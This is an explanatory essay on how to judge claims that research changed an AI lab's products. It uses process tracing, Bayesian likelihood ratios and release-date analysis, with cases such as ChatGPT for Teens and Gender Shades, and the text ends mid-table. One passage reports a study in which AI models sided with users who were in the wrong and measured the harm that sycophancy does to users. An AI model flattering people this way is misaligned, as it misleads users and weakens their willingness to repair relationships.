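# Evidence standards for attributing an AI lab's change to sociotechnical research

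## What it means to say that research changed an AI lab

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large AI models. They revise their models and products many times a year. Researchers at universities, campaign groups and the labs themselves publish studies of the harm those products may do. Sometimes a lab changes something related to a problem soon after a study reports it. Crediting the research with the change is a causal claim about a single event inside a private company, and outsiders usually have little evidence to check it against.

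ChatGPT for Teens shows how such a claim can arise. OpenAI launched this version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 on August 18, 2026, with tighter restrictions on self-harm, violence and eating disorders (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Seven weeks later, the child safety group Common Sense Media published its tests of the product. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the promised guardrails were not working, and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) counted failures in five key areas. If OpenAI then tightened one of those guardrails, Common Sense Media would have good reason to take credit, since a campaign group needs results to point to. OpenAI might agree, because listening to critics makes a company look responsible, or it might say that the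 fix was already under way. Neither statement would be strong evidence by itself.

University researchers have a stake too. Morton (2015) noted in *Progressing research impact assessment* that British research funders had become more explicitly interested in effects beyond the university, and that impact had become one of the measures used to determine universities' public funding.

### What counts as sociotechnical research

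Sociotechnical research studies how an AI system affects people and institutions in use, as distinct from research on the system alone. Chen and Metcalf (2026), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the word to the Tavistock Institute, a British research consultancy that grew out of work for the military in the Second World War. An early client, a coal mine owner, had bought large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. The Tavistock researchers found that the machines had broken up the small, stable teams around which the miners had organized their working lives, and concluded that the owner had to treat machinery and social structure as one system. Chen and Metcalf add that policymakers and AI companies now use the word in widely varying ways, and de Troya, Nouws and colleagues describe its meanings as fragmented.

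*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) offers a workable boundary for sociotechnical research by dividing safety evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In the case of misinformation, a capability test can show whether a model produces false statements. Finding out whether people believe them takes a study of human interaction, because belief depends on who is using the model and how the product presents its output. Damage to public trust in shared media would be a systemic impact. Only the capability test leaves people out, so it falls outside the definition of sociotechnical research unless researchers combine it with work on users or institutions.

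*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured both sycophancy in AI models and its effects on people. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. On average, 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Two experiments with 1,604 people then tested the effects of such answers. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

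Other studies begin with a change that a company has already made. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research that found some users grieve when an AI companion's personality is updated.

It is harder to say that research changed a lab when the lab co-authored it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) has four authors from OpenAI and seven from the MIT Media Lab. It combines automated classification of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day randomized trial with 981 participants. Very high usage was associated with more self-reported signs of dependence. This is clearly sociotechnical research, and no outsider could have done the conversation analysis without OpenAI. But OpenAI surveyed its users in mid-November 2024 and the paper appeared in April 2025, so the publication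 date is a poor guide to when the company learned of the findings. OpenAI also helped shape the research question, and may have taken it up because it was already considering a change.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls an auditor external only if it has no contractual relationship with the company it examines. A study co-authored with the lab can still influence it, since the lab might have acted differently without the study. But by a similar standard, such a study is weak evidence that *outside* research changed the lab, which is usually what people want to claim.

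### Where a lab can make a change

A lab can respond to a finding in at least six places, and outsiders can see some of them far better than others.

| Place | What the lab changes | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The examples a model learns from, and the scoring that favors some answers over others | Almost nothing directly |
| Model specification | The lab's published document on how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude | The text and its revisions, but not how closely training follows them |
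| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's first message | The text, if the lab publishes it or users manage to extract it |
| Pre-release tests | The checks that a model goes through before launch | Whatever the lab chooses to report |
| Release decisions | Whether and when a model goes out, or comes back | Launches and withdrawals, but seldom a quiet delay |
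| Product features | Parental controls, alerts, usage limits | Most of it, by using the product |

The hidden material is also the most informative. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies hold: logs of user interactions, reports of safety incidents, internal test results, and the data and algorithms behind fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behavior). It adds that academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require company approval before publication. The paper concludes that outsiders can hardly verify safety claims at all. That seems about right for training, but it is too pessimistic for changes outsiders can see, such as a rule in a public specification or a new button in an app.

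The teen version of ChatGPT includes Study Hours, a setting any parent can find that turns on a tutoring mode at chosen times. Elgan reported that OpenAI also barred the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Outsiders can check whether the chatbot follows this rule, but not whether OpenAI retrained the model, added a line to the system prompt or filtered the output. The method matters for attribution because a lab can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, while a training run starts long before users see the result.

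None of these changes is the same as a reduction in harm. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 critique of current AI safety practice, treats safety as a property of the whole system of people, organizations and technology. On that view, a lab would deserve little credit for a component that performs well in isolation. Whether research changed a lab is a narrower question than whether it made anyone safer, because research can change a lab without improving safety.

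### How a study and a change can be related

If a lab makes its model less sycophantic a month after Cheng and colleagues publish their study, the study may have caused the change. In that case, nobody at the lab had plans to make it until somebody read the paper and the lab acted. Or the study may have been one contributor. For example, the lab may already have had many complaints and a half-built fix, and the paper persuaded a manager to finish it.

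The research and the lab's change could just as easily have a common cause. Cheng and colleagues open with media reports of chatbots that encouraged delusions, and people at AI labs read the news too. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models after user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so complaints can lead to a fix without any paper being involved. The last possibility is coincidence. The lab might have changed its rewards to get better programming help and reduced flattery as a side effect.

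Research influenced a lab if it affected whether, when or how the lab changed something. In parallel reporting, researchers and a lab describe or act on the same problem, but the research did not influence the lab. This can happen by coincidence or because both responded to a common cause. A common cause is harder to rule out. If the same incidents alarmed the researchers and the lab, the paper and the lab's announcement will have the same topic and perhaps the same examples, so a close resemblance between them is weak evidence of influence.

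A study can make a difference in several separate ways. It affects *whether* a lab acts if the lab would otherwise have done nothing, and *when* the lab acts if it would otherwise have acted later. It affects *what* the lab adopts if the new rule or test comes from the research. It can also affect how the lab justifies the change afterwards, but that is not influence on the change itself.

A change has a trigger, which is the event that made the lab act when it did, and content, which is the rule, test or feature that the lab adopted. The two can have different sources. A lawsuit might push a lab to deal with sycophancy, and its engineers might then measure the problem using the datasets that Cheng and colleagues put online. The lawsuit would be the trigger, and the research would have supplied content. Conversely, press coverage of a paper might lead a lab to rush out a fix that its own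 staff designed.

Justification after the fact is easy to mistake for research influence. A lab may decide on a change for its own reasons, and whoever writes the announcement then looks for a paper to support it. That paper has the clearest written link to the change, even though it played no part in the decision. Research that did influence a lab may never be cited, since Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) found in *Troubling translation* that sociotechnical research takes hold in AI governance largely through relationships.

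Morton makes a related distinction between the uptake, use and impact of research in general. Uptake means that people know the research exists, and use means that they discuss it, adapt it or act on it. Impact includes changes in awareness and attitudes as well as in policy and practice. Influence on a lab is a stricter standard because it requires the lab to change something. A safety team that reads and debates a paper but leaves the model alone has taken up and used the research, and may have changed its views, without meeting that standard.

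### Attribution and contribution

Program evaluators, who assess whether public programs and aid projects work, faced this problem long before AI labs existed. *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2001) sets out an approach to it. Strict attribution means determining how far a result is due to the program rather than to other factors, while contribution means determining whether the program was one of several causes that together produced the result. Mayne meant the approach for cases where an experiment is impractical. A lab's decision is such a case, because nobody can rerun the year without the research to see whether the lab would have decided differently.

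The logic is worth spelling out. Mayne (2012), in *Making causal claims*, describes a contributory cause as a necessary element of a package of factors that together were sufficient for the result. Let R stand for the research, C for user complaints, E for engineers with time to make the fix, and L for a lawsuit. Suppose the lab changes its model under this condition:

(R and C and E) or (L and E)

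The research (R) would have achieved nothing without the complaints (C) and the free engineers (E). R was still a necessary part of the combination, because C and E alone would not have been enough. The three together were sufficient to produce the change, but they were not necessary, because a lawsuit plus free engineers would also have produced it. Philosophers call R an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, trace Mayne's use of the idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

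Nothing in this example is the sole cause, including the engineers, so sole cause is rarely the right claim to test. Research would almost always fail that test, whether or not it mattered. A lab could truthfully deny that a study "caused" its decision even if it would not have made the decision without the study. The case is harder if the complaints, the paper and the lawsuit all arrive together, because the lab would have acted without the paper. The paper may still have affected the timing or content of the decision.

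Mayne's method offers some protection against crediting every paper that anyone at the lab ever opened. The evaluator writes down a theory of change, the steps by which the program should have led to the result, and then looks for evidence of each step and of other causes that could explain the same change. For a lab, the steps might be that staff learn of the study, someone with authority takes it up, the lab makes a decision, and the model changes as a result. If one step didn't happen, that version of the explanation fails. *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2019) also argues that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to the finding, so most press releases would carry little weight.

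BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, a practitioners' guide, describes an evaluation of whether two research centers had contributed to sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. The evaluators held 65 interviews, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They found that the centers had contributed most through national management standards and the certification criteria for timber companies. An AI lab's model specification and pre-release tests are the nearest equivalents, and research might well influence a lab through them. Unlike someone studying an AI lab, though, the forestry evaluators could interview the people involved.

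The method has limits even with good access. BetterEvaluation advises against using it to estimate how large a contribution was, although Mayne and others later explored ways to score its size. Nielsen and Lemire still see a need for agreed quality standards. Some evaluators add process tracing, which finds the cause of a single event by testing rival explanations against evidence from within the case.

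Expectations that any one study changed a lab should start low. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic audit studies of AI systems from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to results such as a product redesign or a new company policy. Most of that work predates today's chatbots, so it is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to require evidence for a claim that a lab changed because of a particular paper.

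A testable claim that research changed an AI lab specifies the study, the change, and whether the study is supposed to have affected the decision to act, its timing or its content. Five kinds of evidence can support or weaken such a claim: the dates of the study and the change, citations in the lab's own documents, measurements of the model's behavior, reasoning about what the lab would have done without the study, and confirmation from outside the lab.

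## How much each kind of evidence should count

Dates, citations and internal documents differ greatly in how much they can prove about a lab's reasons for a change. Analysts can weigh them using process tracing, a method that political scientists developed to explain events like wars and revolutions. Some evaluators add it to contribution analysis. The analyst tests the claim that research led to the change against the evidence, and does the same for rival explanations, such as user complaints, a lawsuit or work already under way.

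In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts evidence by whether it is necessary for accepting a claim and whether it is sufficient. Combining the two criteria gives four tests, which Collier illustrates with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze".

### The four tests

A straw-in-the-wind test is the weakest kind. Passing or failing it changes a claim's plausibility only slightly. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the stable dog did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew whoever took the horse but doesn't prove it. For an AI lab, a straw in the wind might be that an employee shared the study on social media the week it came out. This is weak evidence that the study influenced the lab, because people at AI labs share a lot of papers.

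A claim must pass a hoop test to remain under consideration. For research influence, the obvious test is whether somebody involved in the decision knew of the study's findings before the lab decided. If nobody did, the study cannot have influenced the decision, however closely the two match. Passing the test weakens rival explanations only slightly, because people read many studies that they never act on. BetterEvaluation also uses time order as its example of a hoop test, since a possible cause must come before the outcome. The relevant date is when the lab learned of the findings, which for a co-authored study may be well before publication.

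Passing a hoop test counts for more when the test is hard to pass. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012) takes an example from the economists Drèze and Sen, who held that women had relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, female literacy and survival should also have been relatively high there. They were, and because few poor places could match them, passing the test gave the claim real support. The same reasoning applies when the test is whether a lab knew of a study. Passing it proves almost nothing if the study made headlines around the world, because nearly everyone at the lab will have heard of it. Evidence that the team discussed an obscure workshop paper before deciding counts for much more.

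In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it weakens the claim only a little. At an AI lab, the smoking gun would be a decision record that names the study as the reason for the change. A decision record is an internal document, dated at the time of the decision, that states the options, evidence and reasons. Labs don't write down every reason, and outsiders seldom see what they do write, so the lack of such a record is only weak evidence against the claim. Mahoney adds that failing to find the evidence weakens the claim more when that kind of evidence is normally common. If a lab routinely published its decision records and named its sources in them, a record that left out the study would count heavily against the claim.

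Even a decision record only states reasons, and people do not always give their real ones. Collier's *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) describes a dispute about this. Nina Tannenwald had argued, based partly on what policymakers had said, that a moral taboo helped keep the United States from using nuclear weapons after the Second World War. A critic, Beck, objected that policymakers tell stories, and that studying their stated reasons is different from studying the causes of what they did. Collier disagrees with Beck, and one of the exercises points to complaints about the taboo from officials who opposed it, which partly meet the objection. The equivalent at a lab would be a message from an engineer complaining that a paper had delayed the launch, since the engineer has no obvious reason to flatter the researchers.

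Some smoking guns may be visible from outside. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Wang (2026) notes that evidence can show that each event in a chain took place, but it is harder to show that one event caused the next. For example, proof that a team read a study in March and retrained its model in May doesn't show that the study led to the retraining. Wang's partial solution is to examine the outcome in detail, since different causes typically produce outcomes with different features. Suppose that a lab's new test for sycophancy contained the same 2,000 Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues had selected. The lab could hardly have chosen the same posts independently, so the match would show that the study influenced the content of the change, though something else could still have triggered it.

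A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. An outsider with complete minutes of every meeting about a change could run such a test. If the minutes showed that the lab had approved the old model for release, reopened the question only after reading the study, and discussed no other reason for doing so, the study's influence would be close to certain. If they never mentioned the study or its findings, its influence would be almost ruled out. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, though several tests together can sometimes be as decisive.

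The same evidence can belong to different tests, depending on what one already knows. Collier treats the knife Straker carried as a smoking gun if carrying it was extraordinary, and as a straw in the wind if it was only a bit unusual. Similarly, a citation counts for much more from a lab that almost never cites outside work than from one that ends every announcement with a long reading list, where it is nearly worthless.

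### Putting numbers on the tests

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, argues that words like "necessary" and "sufficient" are too categorical for these tests. Some evidence is always out of reach, people make mistakes in reading the rest, and a better explanation may exist that nobody has considered. So the tests differ by degree, and the degree depends on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule for changing one's mind comes from Bayes' theorem:

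posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if influence) / P(evidence if none)

The prior odds are the odds of influence before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. Odds of 1:4 mean one chance in favor for every four against. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1:4, or 0.25, give a probability of 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

The tests differ in the sizes of the two probabilities in the fraction. In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain if the claim is true, but fairly likely even if it is false. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence may be unlikely either way, but it is far less likely if the claim is false. In a doubly decisive test, the evidence is almost certain if the claim is true and almost impossible if it is false. For a straw in the wind, the two probabilities are close together. Bennett's example of a smoking gun has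 a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding it raises the probability of the explanation from 40% to 73%, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%.

Suppose a lab makes its model less sycophantic soon after a study of sycophancy. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The prior odds that the study led to the change are 1:4, because few academic audits seem to have changed a product.

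| Evidence | Probability if the study influenced the change | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| The change comes within 60 days of the study | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The lab's announcement cites the study | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 65% |
| A decision record names the study as the reason | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 98% |

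For the first item, the odds are 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.375, which gives a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%. Timing raises the probability only a little because a quick change is likely whether or not the study mattered. The lab revises its models often, and the news stories that prompted the researchers may have prompted the lab too. The citation is stronger evidence because labs cite only some of the papers that influence them but cite uninfluential papers even less often. If the study mattered, there is only a 30% chance that a decision record would exist and reach an outsider. The record is still by far the strongest item because it would hardly ever exist if the study had made no difference.

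A missing citation has a probability of 0.5 if the study influenced the lab and 0.9 if it didn't. The ratio is about 0.56, so an announcement that doesn't cite the study lowers the probability of influence from 27% to about 17%. That is a drop of 10 percentage points, compared with a rise of 38 when the announcement does cite it. Critics who argue that a lab can't have been influenced because it never mentioned the paper therefore give a missing citation too much weight. Their argument would be stronger against a lab that reliably credits its sources. If the chance of a citation given influence were 0.9, a missing citation would cut the probability of influence to 4%.

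As Bennett points out, evidence that fits a claim can also count against it if it fits a rival claim better. Suppose the lab announces its fix with a year of its own measurements of the problem. A lab influenced by the study might publish such data, but a lab that had been working on the problem all along would be much more likely to have them, so the likelihood ratio is below 1.

Bennett also uses the rule in reverse to check people's confidence. Someone who goes from 40% to 95% on one piece of evidence must think that evidence is over 28 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false. Starting from 20%, the ratio would have to be 76. Since no probability can exceed 1, a researcher who went from 20% to 95% because of a 60-day gap alone would have to believe that, without the study, the lab had at most a 1.3% chance of making such a change in that time, a figure few people who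 take credit based on timing would defend.

### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each new item adds information to those already counted. Suppose the lab's announcement cites the study, a newspaper reports that the lab credited the study, and the researchers' university issues a press release about the newspaper story. All three items come from one sentence in the announcement, so we should multiply by 5 only once, which raises the probability from 27% to 65%. Multiplying three times would wrongly raise it to 98%, as high as the decision record took it.

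The probabilities for each item have to take account of what is already known. Once the announcement has cited the study, the newspaper story is just as likely whether or not the study influenced anyone, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, show that accidentally counting a fact twice also leaves the result unchanged, because "X and X" is logically the same as X. *The problem of dependency* describes the standard view that evidence from dependent sources is partly redundant and leads to overconfidence.

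Partial dependence is harder to spot. If the same employee wrote both the decision record and the announcement, both might mention the paper because that employee admired it. The record would still add some evidence beyond the citation, but its ratio would be lower than 30. AI research is also a small field where lab staff, academics and journalists talk to one another, so three people who confirm a story may all have heard it from the same person.

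Even independent pieces of evidence can add little if they all count against the same rival explanation. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that the study influenced the lab, 40% that both had a common cause and 40% that the match is a coincidence. The analyst then finds that the study and the lab's announcement cover the same problem, use the same terms and describe the same incidents. These similarities might rule out coincidence, but a common cause, such as news reports that the researchers and the lab had both read, would explain them just as well as influence would. Without coincidence, the probability of influence rises to 20/60, or 33%, and more similarities of this kind cannot raise it further. The analyst needs evidence that would be surprising if the news reports alone had led to the lab's change.

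Weak evidence can still add up. Bennett compares it to tossing a coin. One head doesn't show whether a coin is biased, but a large excess of heads over many tosses is strong evidence that it is. The pieces of evidence have to be separate, though, and few cases involving AI labs offer many that are.

### Causes that worked together

A second common error is to assume that any rival explanation rules out the study. A rival explanation does so only if it and the study could not both have been causes. For example, finding that the lab had received thousands of complaints does not by itself show that the study had no influence.

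Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals*, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, and distinguishes four ways two explanations can be related. They are *mutually exclusive* if accepting one means rejecting the other, as with "the study influenced the change" and "the lab had settled every detail before anyone there heard of the findings." They are *coincident* if their causes contribute to the outcome independently, as when complaints push the product team toward a fix while the study pushes the safety team. In that case, evidence about the complaints doesn't test whether the study had an influence. Explanations are *congruent* if their causes interact, for example because complaints showed that the problem was common and the study showed how to measure it. An *inclusive* explanation extends another one, as "complaints made the lab act, and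 the study shaped what it did" extends "complaints made the lab act."

Zaks concludes that Bayes' rule needs extensive modification for explanations that can be true together. In *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021), Bennett, Charman and Fairfield disagree and derive a contradiction from one of Zaks's proposed formulas. They recommend rewriting the explanations instead, so that each is a complete story and only one can be true. In their view, a statement that some factor "matters" is too vague to test because nobody can tell what evidence to expect if it were true.

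For a lab, the stories might be that complaints alone led to the change, that the study alone did, or that the change needed both. Give them starting probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, so that the study mattered in 20% of cases. Then an internal email turns up saying that complaints are forcing the team's hand. Say that such an email has a probability of 0.8 in either story that involves complaints and 0.1 in the story where the study acted alone. The probability that the study acted alone falls from 10% to about 1%, but the probability that the change needed both rises slightly, to 11%. Overall, the study's chance of having mattered drops from 20% to 12%. An analyst who had treated "the study" and "complaints" as the only two options, and as exclusive, would have got 3%. (These numbers are as illustrative as the earlier ones.)

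Bennett and colleagues seem right about the mathematics, and their approach loses nothing that Zaks wanted to capture. But Zaks's categories are still a useful reminder to ask how two causes relate before counting evidence for one against the other. This difficulty mostly disappears when the question is only whether research influenced a lab at all, because influence includes being one of several causes, so "influence" and "no influence" exclude each other by definition. The complaints might also have been enough without the study, but that depends on what the lab would otherwise have done.

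### Are the probabilities just invented?

The natural objection to this arithmetic is that the numbers are guesses. In medicine, the chance of a positive test in a healthy patient can come from thousands of earlier patients, but there is no such record of lab decisions. Bennett reports that other methodologists, Beach and Pedersen, consider explicit calculation impractical and think it gives a false sense of precision. Multiplication adds to the problem because modest guesses can produce a very confident answer. For example, three items with a ratio of 4 each would turn 20% into 94%.

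*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) applies the method to Fairfield's earlier study of how governments tax economic elites in unequal democracies. Fairfield and Charman describe the exercise as the first of its kind, and concede that nobody can unambiguously specify the probabilities it requires. They value the method partly because it pinpoints where scholars disagree.

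In the sycophancy example, a supporter of the researchers might accept that the lab has a 10% chance of citing a paper that did not influence it. A skeptic might put that chance at 40%, because labs like to look attentive to research. The skeptic's ratio for the citation would then be 1.25 instead of 5, and the probability after the citation would be 32% instead of 65%. Using numbers lets the two see that their disagreement about whether the study mattered comes from how often they think this lab cites papers that changed nothing. They can then look at cases where the lab's plans were clearly settled before a paper appeared.

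According to Bennett, another reason to write the numbers down is that anyone who draws a conclusion from the evidence is already making these assumptions without stating them. A group can also make them together. Bennett cites work by Abell in which a panel of trained researchers estimated likelihood ratios from shared evidence. Strong evidence can bring people's estimates closer even if they start far apart. A skeptic who began at 5% instead of 20%, but accepted the three ratios in the table, would finish at 92% instead of 98%.

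The 98% depends heavily on the assumption that a decision record naming the study would almost never turn up if the study had made no difference, so readers should not treat it as a measurement. If the lab chooses which records to release and likes to be seen listening to researchers, that chance might be 0.1 instead of 0.01, which would lower the answer to 85%. The ranking of the evidence is more reliable than any of the percentages, because with those numbers timing would still add very little support, and the citation and the record would still provide most of it.

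### A scale for claims of influence

Evaluators also need agreed thresholds. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016) observe in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* that people who commission evaluations care a great deal about contribution, but existing approaches offer little guidance on how strongly the data support a claim of contribution. For claims about AI labs, the evidence probably supports a scale of no more than four steps.

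| Step | What one can claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Coincident | The change followed the study and dealt with the same problem | Reliable dates for both |
| Plausible | The study may well have influenced the change | Proof that people involved in the decision knew of the findings beforehand, and at least one item that favors influence over parallel reporting, such as a citation |
| Contributory | The study was probably one of the causes of whether, when or how the lab acted | A smoking gun, such as a decision record or a feature that could hardly have come from anywhere else, or several independent weaker items of similar combined strength; and a check of the main rival explanations |
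| Established | The study was a cause, beyond reasonable doubt | Everything required for a contributory claim, plus confirmation from a source that depends on neither the lab nor the researchers, and no remaining rival that explains the evidence as well without the study |

On this scale, "coincident" means only that the study and the change were close in time and subject. Zaks uses the word in a stronger sense, for two real causes. A claim gets no rating if it fails the hoop test because the lab decided on the change before anyone there knew of the findings.

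In the worked example, the claim is "coincident" at 27%. The citation can make it "plausible" if the decision-makers knew of the findings in time. The decision record can make it "contributory" once somebody has checked the main rival explanations. Even at 98%, the claim isn't "established", because a single record from the lab's own files could be selective.

If OpenAI tightened a guardrail that Common Sense Media had faulted in ChatGPT for Teens, the claim that the group's tests led to the change would start out as coincident. Proof that OpenAI knew about the tests would add little, since the press covered them. To make the claim plausible, Common Sense Media would need evidence of something OpenAI would have been less likely to do or say if it had already been planning the fix.

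## What the order and spacing of dates can show

A claim of influence passes the hoop test only if the lab learned of the findings before it decided on the change. Outsiders rarely know either date. People who credit research with a change tend to compare the dates of the paper's publication and the lab's announcement, because those are easy to find.

A typical change has at least six dates behind it.

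| Event | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|
| The finding exists | Test dates in the paper, earlier talks, a thesis or a draft |
| The lab learns of it | Nothing, unless the researchers kept their emails |
| The lab decides to act | Nothing but the lab's own later account |
| The lab trains the model or writes the rule | Nothing for training; a revision history for some public documents |
| The change reaches users | Release notes, which can be late or incomplete |
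| The lab announces it | The announcement |

A lab can change a model before it updates its published guidance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and expanded the mental health guidance in its Model Spec on October 27. Anyone who dated the change by the Model Spec could credit it to a study from mid-October, when users already had the updated model.

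Release notes can also appear weeks after the change they describe. OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10, 2026, partly by mistake, but the entry disclosing the reduction is dated February 4. A researcher who noticed the difference during those 25 days would have found no matching change in the notes.

### Why publication is a poor stand-in for awareness

A lab can learn of a finding well before it is in print. Many researchers post a preprint, a public version that has not yet been peer reviewed, months before the final paper. Some warn the company privately. In a joint study the lab may see the data as they come in, as OpenAI could in its work with the MIT Media Lab. Staff also move between universities and companies and take what they know with them.

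The best-documented example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The audit tested how well each program could tell men's faces from women's, and all three did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to all three companies on December 19, 2017, in a version that did not name them. The *New York Times* reported the study and named the companies on February 9, 2018.

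In the follow-up study *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months: IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Where the count starts matters, and it starts at the private disclosure on December 19. Microsoft announced its update on a Tuesday, and Fortune (2018) covered it on Wednesday, June 27, so the announcement came on June 26, exactly 189 days after the disclosure.

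| Company | New version | Days after private disclosure | Days after the *Times* article | Days after the conference talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | February 23, 2018 | 66 | 14 | –1 |
| Microsoft | June 26, 2018 | 189 | 137 | 122 |
| Face++ | June 27, 2018 | 190 | 138 | 123 |

The last column counts from February 24, when the researchers presented the paper at a conference. IBM's update came a day earlier, but the company had known of the results for two months. AI News reported that IBM replied on the day it received them. Somebody who used the conference date as the publication date would wrongly conclude that the study could not have influenced the update.

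Even these dates are uncertain. In a question-and-answer page for MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project, Buolamwini dates the disclosure to December 22. IBM's release date is less certain. IBM's developer documentation links details of the "enhanced Face model" to release notes from April 2, 2018, which would be day 104. Perhaps IBM released the model in stages, or revised it again in April. The three-day discrepancy in the disclosure date hardly matters, but the gap between February 23 and April 2 could decide whether a change falls within a 60-day window.

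### What the order showed about IBM and Microsoft

Fourteen days is suspiciously quick for a change prompted by research. In *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the new model used half a million images and a different neural network, and that IBM had been working on it for "roughly eight to nine months". Counting back from February 2018 puts the start of that work around May or June 2017, about half a year before the researchers wrote to the company. Puri added that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper."

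Puri's account is plausible, because a company could hardly assemble that much data and train a new network in two weeks, and even 66 days would have been tight. It isn't proof, because IBM had an interest in appearing to be ahead of its critics. If Puri was right, the claim that *Gender Shades* made IBM decide to improve its model fails the hoop test.

The dates are consistent with claims that Buolamwini's study affected the timing or content of the release. IBM had the results for two months before the new version came out, and Puri said that the company had addressed her questions directly, "including her benchmark" (the set of faces she had used to test the programs). Her work might have led IBM to release the new version sooner or change what it checked, even if the project was already running. A lab makes many decisions during a project, and a study can arrive too late to affect the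 first but in time to affect the rest, so one date can't settle whether the study influenced the project's start, the release's timing and its content.

IBM may also have heard something earlier. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* says the project began in 2016 as Buolamwini's master's thesis, and Buolamwini had already described in a TED talk how software failed to detect her face. IBM's engineers may have seen the talk. Any influence it had on them would be attributable to Buolamwini but not to the study, because she had not yet run the study's tests.

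Microsoft's case is harder to date because Gebru, one of the paper's authors, was working at Microsoft Research in New York by the time it came out, the affiliation listed in the paper. She had done the research as a graduate student at Stanford. Microsoft's announcement credits Hanna Wallach, a senior researcher in its New York lab, and her colleagues with helping the product team understand bias. The findings could easily have reached that team through a colleague before the official email did. Nothing shows that they did, but December 19 is only the latest date on which Microsoft could have learned of them. In February the company told Buolamwini that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, but didn't say when.

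The three companies also show that a fixed window can work badly. A 60-day window starting at the *Times* article would include only IBM, the one company known to have said that its project began before the disclosure, and one starting at the disclosure would include none of them.

When a change follows research too soon for the lab to have done the work in between, the timing counts against influence. Larger changes need more time. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's notes, lists, in an entry for October 29, 2026, OpenAI's reorganization of its whole Model Spec around five values. That was about three weeks after Common Sense Media published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI had probably started a rewrite on that scale before the tests came out, although it could have added a sentence or two in response to them.

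### How often a change would follow by chance

The chance that an update follows soon after a study by accident is easy to estimate. Suppose a lab makes *r* relevant updates a year, at random times that have nothing to do with the study. In a window of *w* days after publication, the expected number of updates is rw/365. If the updates follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events at random times, the chance of seeing none is exp(−rw/365). The chance of at least one is:

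1 − exp(−rw/365)

| Relevant updates a year | Example | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT updates that OpenAI linked to flattery | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | Amazon's face analysis, 2016–2019 | 7% | 15% | 28% |
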